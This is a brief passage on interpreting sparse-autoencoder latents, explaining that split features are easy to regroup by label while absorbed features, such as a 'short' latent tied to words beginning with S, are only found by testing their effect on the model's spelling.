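Grouping latents is easiest when a broad feature has split cleanly, as with the upper- and lower-case latents for words that begin with L. Absorption is harder to repair, because an analyst who groups latents by their labels has no reason to put the "short" latent with the one for words that begin with S. Testing its effect on the model's spelling would show that it belongs there, but the analyst would have to think of running that test.
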